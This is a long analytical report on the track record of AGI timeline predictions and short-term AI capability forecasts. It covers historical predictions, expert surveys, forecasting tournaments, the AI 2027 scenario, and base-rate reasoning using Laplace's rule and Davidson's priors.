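All three conditions come from looking back at known outcomes, so they are suggestions to test on new cases. The four cases also can't supply a base rate. Only two of them are forecasts that have come due, and both were partly right. People remember AOL Time Warner because of its large losses, and Rosenberg chose an industry where convergence had already happened. A usable base rate would need a list compiled without regard to outcomes, such as every convergence forecast in the keynote speeches at one trade show over ten years, including forgotten ones.

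## How have dated predictions of AGI fared?

People have been predicting dates for AGI since the 1960s, and it has not arrived by any of the dates that have passed. Critics of convergence forecasts often cite this record. It is good evidence against some of the forecasters, but weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive.

### Three early deadlines

| Forecaster | Prediction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
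| Herbert Simon, 1965 | Machines will be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do" | 1985 |
| I. J. Good, 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine", far better than any person at every intellectual activity, is "more probable than not" in the 20th century | End of 2000 |
| Marvin Minsky (attributed), 1970 | A machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years | 1978 |

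Simon and Minsky were founders of AI research, and Good was a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing. The third quotation comes from a *Life* magazine article by the journalist Brad Darrach. Minsky disputed having said it, so it should not count against him, although critics of AI still repeat it.

Of the two undisputed predictions, Simon's was worse. He wrote that machines "will" have this ability, which amounts to a probability of 1 and gives the worst possible Brier score, 1. Good claimed only that the machine was more likely than not. If he meant 60%, his score is 0.36.

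### Is AGI always twenty years away?

Famous failed predictions are a poor sample because people remember them for having failed. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human mental abilities.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He used the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, the 50% year if the forecaster gave one, and the median expert's answer if the prediction came from a group. If the prediction was for partial AI or superintelligent AI, he used its date unchanged. He also had to decide whether phrases such as "within thirty years" meant a range or an end date.

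The predictions commonly differed by fifty years. But 34 of the 95, or 36%, put AI 16 to 25 years away. One explanation is that this horizon is close enough to make the work seem relevant, but too distant for anyone to check the prediction during the forecaster's career. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for another popular theory, that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected life.

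Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, reported that this finding came from a spreadsheet error. The published data did not divide forecasters into experts and non-experts, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake. The dataset therefore cannot show whether experts predict any better than other people. Sarma and colleagues still quoted the finding in their 2026 study for RAND.

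The clustering around twenty years does not depend on that error, but it has other weaknesses. People who expect AI soon are probably more likely to publish a date. Armstrong and Sotala also noted that the 15 predictions that had already failed had much the same horizons as the rest. That comparison is weak because the failed group is small and could include only predictions whose dates had passed by 2012.

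### What company leaders have said

The writer jessicata, who grades AI predictions every year on the forum LessWrong, collected most of the statements below. The verdicts are as of early December 2026.

| Speaker | Statement | Made | Due | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | AI will probably be "smarter than any single human next year" | March 2024 | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Digital superintelligence "may happen this year", and if not, "next year for sure" | 2025 | End of 2026 | Open, but a miss is very likely |
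| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | In three to six months, "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | March 2025 | September 2025 | Late |
| Anthropic | "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | March 2025 | Early 2027 | Open |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AGI "will probably get developed during this president's term" | January 2025 | January 2029 | Open |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | AGI is "probably like 3-5 years away" | 2025 | 2028 to 2030 | Open |

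Musk's first prediction did not specify a test. jessicata marked it "mostly false" and added that it was hard to grade because AI is far better at some tasks than at others. His second prediction set a much stricter standard, defining superintelligence as "smarter than any human at anything". Its deadline is still a few weeks away, but even the optimists quoted in the news in November 2026 gave later dates. The headline of *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) states that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year".

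The verdict on Amodei's prediction about code depends on whether "the code" means all lines written anywhere or only the code that companies use. jessicata dismissed the number of lines as irrelevant and marked the prediction false. A commenter pointed to an evaluation that found it false even for lines of code at Anthropic. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories, so it is fairer to call the prediction late than wrong, although "most" may still be less than 90%.

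Amodei was more cautious about "powerful AI" than his company, Anthropic. In an October 2024 essay he wrote that it "could" come as early as 2026, a claim no outcome could disprove. Anthropic's statement five months later began with "we expect" and listed abilities that included matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, working on complex tasks for days or weeks, and interacting with the physical world. One reader of jessicata's list argued that the statement covers only tasks a laureate could finish in hours, days or perhaps weeks, whereas a prize-winning discovery takes years. Whether the forecast is judged correct in early 2027 could depend on whether it is read this way or as also requiring such discoveries.

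Altman's and Hassabis's dates overlap, but the two men may not be predicting the same event. Hassabis's benchmark for AGI is a system that could invent a theory like relativity using only the information Einstein had. A system could do most paid work without passing that test. Altman's sentence does not include a definition.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists 11 prominent predictions, five of which had been settled by September 2026. It grades one as a hit, the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses include Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. That verdict is debatable because Altman wrote only that the first agents "may" do so.

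The resulting 20% success rate is a poor base rate for company leaders, because the site deliberately picks the "loudest" predictions. jessicata also found that most of the graded predictions about 2025 had overestimated AI, and warned that people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to make notable short-term predictions. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared a wider group of forecasts with 18 months of progress and found company leaders only slightly too optimistic. A reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. That adjustment is useful for short-term capability forecasts, but nobody has been able to test it on AGI.

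### What AI researchers have said

Surveys avoid some of this selection because the organisers choose whom to ask. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It asked them about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asked about the "full automation of labour", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions are about feasibility, not adoption.

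| Survey | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Years away | Year with a 50% chance of full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |

The first row combines results from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) with later figures from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The HLMI date barely changed in the six years to 2022, then moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect on opinion.

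These results do not fit the idea that AGI is always twenty years away. If researchers had kept predicting AGI the same number of years ahead, the 2061 date would have slipped to 2068 by 2023, but it came closer. The 2024 survey of over 1,000 respondents may already be out of date too. Its median date for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054, but Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

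The dates deserve much less confidence than their direction. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the 2023 respondents put full automation of occupations 69 years after HLMI. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap, but suggested that some respondents may have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, or may have answered about adoption despite the instructions. The occupation question also came after questions about specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made the remaining difficulties more vivid.

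The form of the question also affects the answers. Half of the respondents named the year by which an event would reach a given probability, and the other half gave its probability by a given year. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports the median answers before any statistical processing.

| Question in the 2023 survey | Median answer |
|---|---|
| In how many years will there be a 50% chance of HLMI? | 20 years |
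| How likely is HLMI within 20 years? | 30% |
| How likely is HLMI within 40 years? | 50% |
| In how many years will there be a 50% chance of full automation? | 70 years |
| How likely is full automation within 50 years? | 10% |

The first and third answers give dates 20 years apart for the same 50% chance. The organisers assigned the two forms of the question at random, so the difference is very unlikely to reflect real disagreement between the groups. Grace and colleagues weighted the two forms equally because nobody knows which is more accurate. The headline date of 2047 therefore depends partly on that choice.

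Another pair of answers resembles the conjunction fallacy. The median chance of HLMI within 20 years was 30%, but *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours' review of expert forecasts, reports a median chance of only 10% that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2043, the same horizon. Machines that do every task better than people could also do an AI researcher's job, so HLMI cannot be more likely than that by the same date.

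Adamczewski combined the answers about tasks and occupations and got a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Researchers disagreed widely, with the middle half giving probabilities between 1% and 60% for 2048. He found that the media and other writers had reported the HLMI date, 2047, far more often than the later date for occupations, 2116. A strategy document that cites only 2047 gives the earlier of the survey's two answers and omits the other.

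The low response rate is a smaller problem than it looks. Only 15% of the researchers contacted in 2023 responded, but according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond, and they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than others did. This bias would make the survey's dates too late.

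### Forecasts made in 2026

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked for forecasts of when AGI will arrive. It defines AGI as a commercial AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost. AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of the panel agree that such a system exists.

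According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. If it happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, who have proven records in forecasting tournaments, also said 80% but put the median year at 2047.

The 2050 median assumes that AGI arrives this century, and the experts' answers put the chance that it does not at 20%. Allowing for that, they imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which would put the even-odds date in the late 2050s rather than 2050. These figures are approximate, because multiplying two medians does not reproduce any one person's forecast.

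Other groups expected AGI much sooner. On Metaculus, the median date moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues. 80,000 Hours points out that the Metaculus definition is too strict because it requires general robotic abilities, and too loose because a system could meet it without being able to do most remote jobs.

The recent forecasts with the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. A company would rather rely on such a system alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. That milestone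 is close to LEAP's definition of AGI, yet the two groups' forecasts, made six months apart, differed by more than twenty years.

New evidence explains part of the difference. The main reason for the November forecast was a report from the evaluator METR that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. The LEAP panel had answered before that report appeared. The acceleration surprised Lifland and colleagues. In their forecasts from less than three months earlier, the probability that AI would speed up progress that much by November was below 4%, even under their most aggressive member's model.

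Such dates can also move both earlier and later. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracked named forecasters who use similar definitions. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. Several, including Amodei, moved them later during 2025, and everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved them earlier again. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, moved his date from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025, and his team's November forecast returned to 2027. A date that moves three years and back within about a year is not accurate to the year, even though it is sensible to revise a forecast in response to evidence.

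### "They were always wrong before"

Until AGI exists, every predicted deadline that has passed must have been missed. An observer in December 2026 would therefore see the same list of failures whether AGI was going to arrive in 2030 or in 2130. This weakens the common argument that the latest predictions are wrong because people have always been wrong about AGI.

Sarma and colleagues also point out that AGI is a one-time event that has not occurred, so nobody yet has a record of predicting its date correctly. That includes sceptics, since someone who predicted in 1970 that AGI would take two centuries has not been proved right either. A good record on short-term, well-defined questions may not carry over to forecasting AGI.

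Missed deadlines do not show that an event will never happen. In 1958 Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997.

Past failure should still lower a forecast somewhat, and the *rule of succession*, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, gives a simple way to calculate how much. If something has happened s times in n trials, the chance that it happens in the next trial is:

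(s + 1) / (n + 2)

If each year since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, where AI research began as a field, counts as one trial, and 2026 ends without AGI, there will have been 70 failures and no successes. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of AGI in 2027 is then 1/72, or 1.4%, and the chance by the end of 2035 is 9/80, or 11%.

Treating each prediction as a trial would be worse than treating each year as one. The 15 failed predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's data would then give the next prediction a 1/17 chance of coming true, but they were not 15 separate attempts to build AGI. If AGI arrived tomorrow, every prediction with a later deadline would come true at once.

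Even with years as trials, the rule has an odd starting point. Before any trials it gives a probability of one half, which implies an even chance of AGI in 1957 and a 90% chance by the end of 1965. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, addressed this in *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021). He replaced the one half with a more plausible chance of success in the first year, f. After n years of failure, the chance of success within the next k years is:

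k / (1/f + n + k − 1)

Davidson considered values of f from 1/1000 to 1/100 reasonable and used 1/300 as his central value. The table applies his formula to two nine-year periods, one at the start of AI research and one after 70 years of failure.

| Chance of AGI in the first year | Chance in 1957–1965, seen from 1956 | Chance in 2027–2035, after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (rule of succession) | 90% | 11% |
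| 1/100 | 8.3% | 5.1% |
| 1/300 | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| 1/1000 | 0.9% | 0.8% |

The effect of 70 years of failure on a forecaster's estimate depends mainly on how optimistic the forecaster was at the beginning. The estimate falls to an eighth of what it was for someone who expected AGI almost immediately, as Simon nearly did. It falls by less than a fifth for someone who started at 1/300 and so always expected a long wait.

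Calendar years may also be the wrong unit for counting trials, because far more people and computing power go into AI now than in 1960. Davidson tried counting them by growth in research effort and in computing, which gives recent years more weight. His central estimate across these versions was about an 8% chance that, by 2036, software could do virtually any mental task as well as a person, at no greater cost. He published this in 2021 and deliberately left out evidence about how close existing systems were to AGI.

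That evidence can easily outweigh the starting point. Suppose an assessor starts with the 5.1% in the table and reads a company's claim that there is a 70% chance AGI will arrive by the end of 2035. Reaching 70% requires evidence that is about 44 times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it does not. Starting from 2.4%, the ratio must be about 96. Both ratios are demanding, but rapid, measurable progress in AI could meet them. Another list of missed deadlines would hardly change the calculation.

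## Have recent forecasts of AI capability been too fast or too slow?

Many short-term forecasts of AI capability have come due since 2022, and most were too slow. A few were too fast, mainly those from company leaders and one deliberately bold scenario. Most of these forecasts concern *benchmarks*, standard sets of problems that developers use to compare AI models. Benchmarks make forecasts easy to score but cover only part of what AGI would have to do.

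### A tournament from 2022

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. The table shows the probabilities that participants gave to results that AI later achieved, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

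| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each row counts as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' Brier score is about 0.82 and the experts' about 0.58, both much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every question a 50% chance. But four questions are a small sample, and they were not independent, because faster progress in language models pushed all four in the same direction.

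The same people made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting faster progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, but the superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and the experts 60 times as much.

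The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about AI, hydrogen and carbon capture. This made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about the other two, and the two groups did almost equally well over all 38 questions. A company that forecasts the convergence of AI with new energy technology could easily be too cautious about AI and too hopeful about the energy technology.

Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Both rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but the median still did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

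Older evidence is more mixed. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2016 also predicted dates for 32 specific milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, written after the launch of ChatGPT, judged their answers "just right" overall. According to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy, forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI publications. The tendency to underestimate AI may therefore apply mostly to benchmark scores.

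### A survey about 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked 421 people, recruited mainly through social media and its own newsletter, to forecast AI progress over the following year. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, far earlier than the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys did. Their forecasts therefore show how accurately people who already expected rapid progress predicted the year ahead.

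| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contest tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics with checkable answers) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

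On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the code the model starts with, and 1 matches human experts. The respondents were almost exactly right about RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on Cybench and OSWorld, and too high on SWE-bench Verified. Some respondents had an advantage because OpenAI's o3 model came out while the survey was open and raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%.

The organisers accidentally made the Cybench question harder by telling respondents that the best score was 35%, when the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45%, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*. Respondents expected 27 points of progress, which would have given 72% from the correct starting point, still ten points below the actual score. From a few dozen written explanations, Epoch AI concluded that many people had reasoned from how hard the tasks looked instead of extending the trend.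 Others thought that companies would not want to publish high scores on a test of hacking ability.

Respondents forecast scores close to 90% on SWE-bench Verified, arguing that scores usually approach their ceiling quickly once they start to climb. In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, also judged her benchmark forecasts somewhat too high.

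The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the dangers its models posed. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomous behaviour and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, so the forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, no better than giving each a 50% chance. Epoch AI thinks respondents underestimated how much a model could help someone with little training in biology. But OpenAI decides these ratings itself, partly as a precaution, so they measure capability less directly than test scores do.

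### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described how AI might develop from simple agents in 2025 to superintelligence by the end of 2027. Its authors regarded 2027 as the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later because their forecasts had a long tail of late dates. They therefore thought progress would probably be slower than in the scenario.

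In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated a "pace of progress" multiplier for each numerical prediction. The multiplier is 1 if reality kept pace with the scenario and 0.5 if it moved half as fast. They estimated that, overall, reality moved at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace through the end of 2025.

That figure depends heavily on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the multipliers. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, where progress had mostly kept pace with the forecast. The mean of all 15 multipliers was 75% and the median 84%. They combined the predictions within each category and then combined the categories, so computing power counted only once, and the result was 58% to 66%. They reasoned that most of the uncertainty lies in how much capability a given amount of computing power produces. That is a good reason, but a critic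 could use the median and put the figure at 84%.

The individual predictions also left room for judgement:

- **Software faults.** The scenario had AI scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, starting from 72%. The best actual score was 74.5%.
- **Length of coding tasks.** METR measures a *task time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate. Compared with a typical run of the authors' forecasting model, the horizon at 80% success grew at 1.04 times the predicted pace. Compared with the curve on the graph that the authors first published, which contained an error, it grew at 0.66 times the pace.
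- **Competition.** The leading company was supposed to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals. In reality the lead was more like zero to two months.
- **Research speed.** The multiplier for *uplift*, the amount by which AI speeds up AI research, was only 17%. In a comment on the newsletter Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo explained that uplift had grown at about the expected rate, but from a lower starting point than the authors had assumed in April 2025.

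In the scenario, AI advances from automated coding to superintelligence between about 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the period would run from about 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then shifted it later, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future.

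In July 2026 they added a note that newer data put the pace at about 75%. The following month, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%. Some of this rise may come from a change in the list of predictions, because the update left out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the miss on SWE-bench Verified, and the computing predictions for late 2025. It also acknowledged a miss in the mid-2026 part of the scenario, in which China merges its AI projects and prioritizes acquiring computing power.

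By November, Lifland and colleagues thought, based on their calculations from METR's estimates, that AI was speeding up AI research by an amount the scenario doesn't reach until five months later. But METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, so the five-month lead is very uncertain.

Evidence on task length suggests the opposite. A typical run of the original model reaches about three working weeks at 80% success by the end of 2026, according to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog. In October, Todd thought task length was on track to reach six hours by the end of the year. The model's curve bends sharply upwards, so keeping pace with it was much easier in 2025 than in 2026.

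### The expert panel

LEAP, the panel whose median AGI date was 2050, also forecasts benchmark results. It made some of these forecasts only weeks or months before the results came out.

| Measure | Date of survey | Median expert's forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), difficult programming problems | November–December 2025 | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% just after the survey closed |
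| Longest task at 80% success | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May 2026 |

The programming result, which looks like five years of progress in a few weeks, came from a small test. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a reader pointed out that the set contained 15 problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five, but earlier models had already solved three of those. Panellists also disagreed widely, and a quarter of the superforecasters had expected fast progress, forecasting at least 60% by 2030.

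A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model almost reached the task-length forecast for the end of 2026 while the survey was still open. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert gave even odds that a model would manage eight-hour tasks by 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028 and the median member of the public said 2037.

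Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, has published his own FrontierMath forecasts, which were higher than most. He expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

### Which groups came closest?

In his comparison of forecasts, Todd found company leaders only slightly too optimistic. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most, followed by AI experts. He thought *AI 2027* was one of the most accurate forecasts.

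He also scored his own predictions. In March 2025, he had published numerical projections of what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if trends continued. About three of these were on track, and three or four were too slow. Of the results for his formal LEAP forecasts, three fell within the ranges he had given and two were far above them.

This candour is useful, but Todd was not a neutral judge. He argued in a 2025 article that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and a finding that nearly everyone expected progress to be slower than it was supports that argument. He also chose which forecasts to compare. His ranking fits the 2022 tournament, where superforecasters gave much lower probabilities than experts did. It fits the panel's task-length forecasts less well, because superforecasters expected slightly faster progress than experts did.

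The AI Digest respondents also complicate the ranking, because many had only a few years of experience in AI, yet their median benchmark forecasts were much closer to the actual results than those of the tournament's experts. This is partly because they forecast one year ahead instead of three. The survey also attracted people who expected fast progress, and progress in 2025 happened to be fast, so their results don't show that they would do as well in a slow year.

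### Mathematics

The largest error was in the December 2024 survey, in which AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics. The question's example was the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid flow (Klainerman, 2026, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, used the company's internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Another problem solved in 2026 was to find a polynomial whose symmetries form the Mathieu group M23, the last of the 26 "sporadic" groups (exceptional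 structures in algebra) for which no such polynomial was known.

A median forecast of 2054 still allows some chance of success as early as 2026. If the typical researcher's forecast followed an exponential distribution with a median of 30 years, the chance of success within the first 21 months would be 1 − 2^(−1.75/30), or about 4%. This result alone does not prove that the forecast was unreasonable, but the errors on other tests of mathematics were in the same direction, which makes bad luck a weaker explanation.

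More recent forecasts still differed. In a 2025 LEAP survey reported by Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. Todd had put the chance by December 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few to predict such progress, in July 2025. Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

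Whether the proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts also depends on the wording of the question. Because Alpöge worked with the models, the proof would count under a question about what people can do with AI, but not under one about what AI can do alone.

### Why the forecasts were too slow

Todd traced many of his errors to how he treated the 2024 speedup in AI progress. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued.

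Small differences in growth rate compound over time. In an invented example, a measure of ability doubles every eight months on the old trend and every four months on the new one. Over two years, it grows 8-fold on the old trend and 64-fold on the new one. A forecaster who assumes a six-month doubling time expects 16-fold growth, which is a quarter of the growth that occurs if the new trend holds.

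Adjusting a forecast towards past experience follows the logic of reference class forecasting, but here it was hard to choose which past period to use. Extending a trend, the simple rule that did so well in the 2022 tournament, has the same weakness, because ten years of data and one year of data can give very different lines. Todd was not the only one to expect a slowdown. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a revision from expecting progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025 to expecting it to be clearly faster.

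Todd also made an error in comparing percentages. He had treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a gain of two points, which implied that a score of 10% would next rise to 12%. He now thinks doubling is the better comparison, which implies a rise from 10% to 20%. A score above 50% cannot double, but forecasters can avoid this limit by working with odds, the ratio of problems solved to problems not solved.

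On FrontierMath, for example, the score rose from 2% to 40.7% during 2025, so the odds grew about 34-fold, from 2:98 to about 41:59. The table extends that year's progress by nine months, to September 2026, in two ways.

| Starting score, end of 2024 | Same gain in points per month | Same growth in odds per month | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (before o3) | 70% | 91% | 94% |
| 24% (after o3) | 53% | 55% | 94% |

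With the lower starting score, the odds method comes close to the result and the linear method misses by 24 points. With the higher one, both methods miss by a lot. Odds are a better scale than percentages for scores that start near zero, but forecasters still have to choose the right starting point.

Forecasters also treated hard tasks as a barrier. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving difficult problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. In May 2026, an AI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. One contributor to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) then considered a similar barrier, that AI might be able to find only proofs that need a short sequence of hints. He doubted that this would remain true for even two years, and added that people also find proofs that need a long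 sequence of hints very difficult.

FrontierMath's collection of unsolved research problems gives some evidence about this. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) lists how many had been solved by autumn 2026, sorted by how important a solution would be.

| Importance | Problems | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | 22 | 6 | 27% |
| Solid result | 18 | 2 | 11% |
| Major advance | 6 | 1 | 17% |
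| Breakthrough | 3 | 1 | 33% |

The share does not fall steadily as importance rises, which counts against a simple barrier. But the numbers are tiny, and people working with AI, not AI alone, solved both problems in the last two rows. The overall rate of 20% is also far below the 90% that *Calabi-Yau at 50* gives for well-defined research problems. Some gap was to be expected, since the collection contains only problems that mathematicians had already failed to solve.

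A detailed model can fail because of a single input. Cotra used trends in spending, hardware and *algorithmic progress* (getting the same results from less computing) to estimate when AI would become transformative. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a later review, which found that her figures for spending and hardware were close but her figure for algorithmic progress was far too low, at 30% a year instead of 200%. Over five years, those rates compound to a 3.7-fold gain and a 243-fold gain, respectively. Her figure came mainly from a study of one relatively easy image-recognition task, where researchers had already found most of the improvements. Cotra had said she was least sure of this input.

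### Do good benchmark forecasts make AGI dates credible?

A forecaster who is right about benchmarks may still be wrong about AGI. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the 38 resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with forecasters' beliefs about catastrophic risks this century. Neither result shows that one group's long-term views deserve more trust.

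Two people can also agree on every benchmark and disagree about AGI. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. They differ mainly over how much benchmarks measure. RE-Bench tasks, for example, are tidy and give quick feedback, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many jobs running at once. A model could therefore outscore human experts on RE-Bench without being able to run a research project.

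The same objection applies to *AI 2027*. A reader of Second Thoughts argued that the scenario describes steady progress until early 2027 and then a sudden leap in which AI takes over most office work. Accurate predictions about the steady progress do not confirm the leap. The newsletter's author thought the most important part of the forecast was uplift, or how much AI speeds up its own development, because the leap depends on it. Uplift had one of the lowest grades in February. METR's later estimate of AI-driven acceleration addresses part of this objection because it measures uplift instead of test scores. It does not show whether faster research will produce AI that can handle messy work.

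The size of the adjustment depends on how differently those who expected AGI early and those who expected it late would have predicted the evidence. Suppose rapid benchmark progress was 90% likely if AGI would arrive by 2035 and 60% likely if it would not (both numbers are invented). Seeing that progress would raise a starting probability of 5.1% only to 7.5%. The mathematical results should move an assessor further, because many researchers who expected AGI late also expected those results late. A company that cites them in support of its AGI date has evidence for faster progress in reasoning, but little for the robots and factories in the same forecast.

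The 2022 tournament included a more direct test of AGI forecasts, a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

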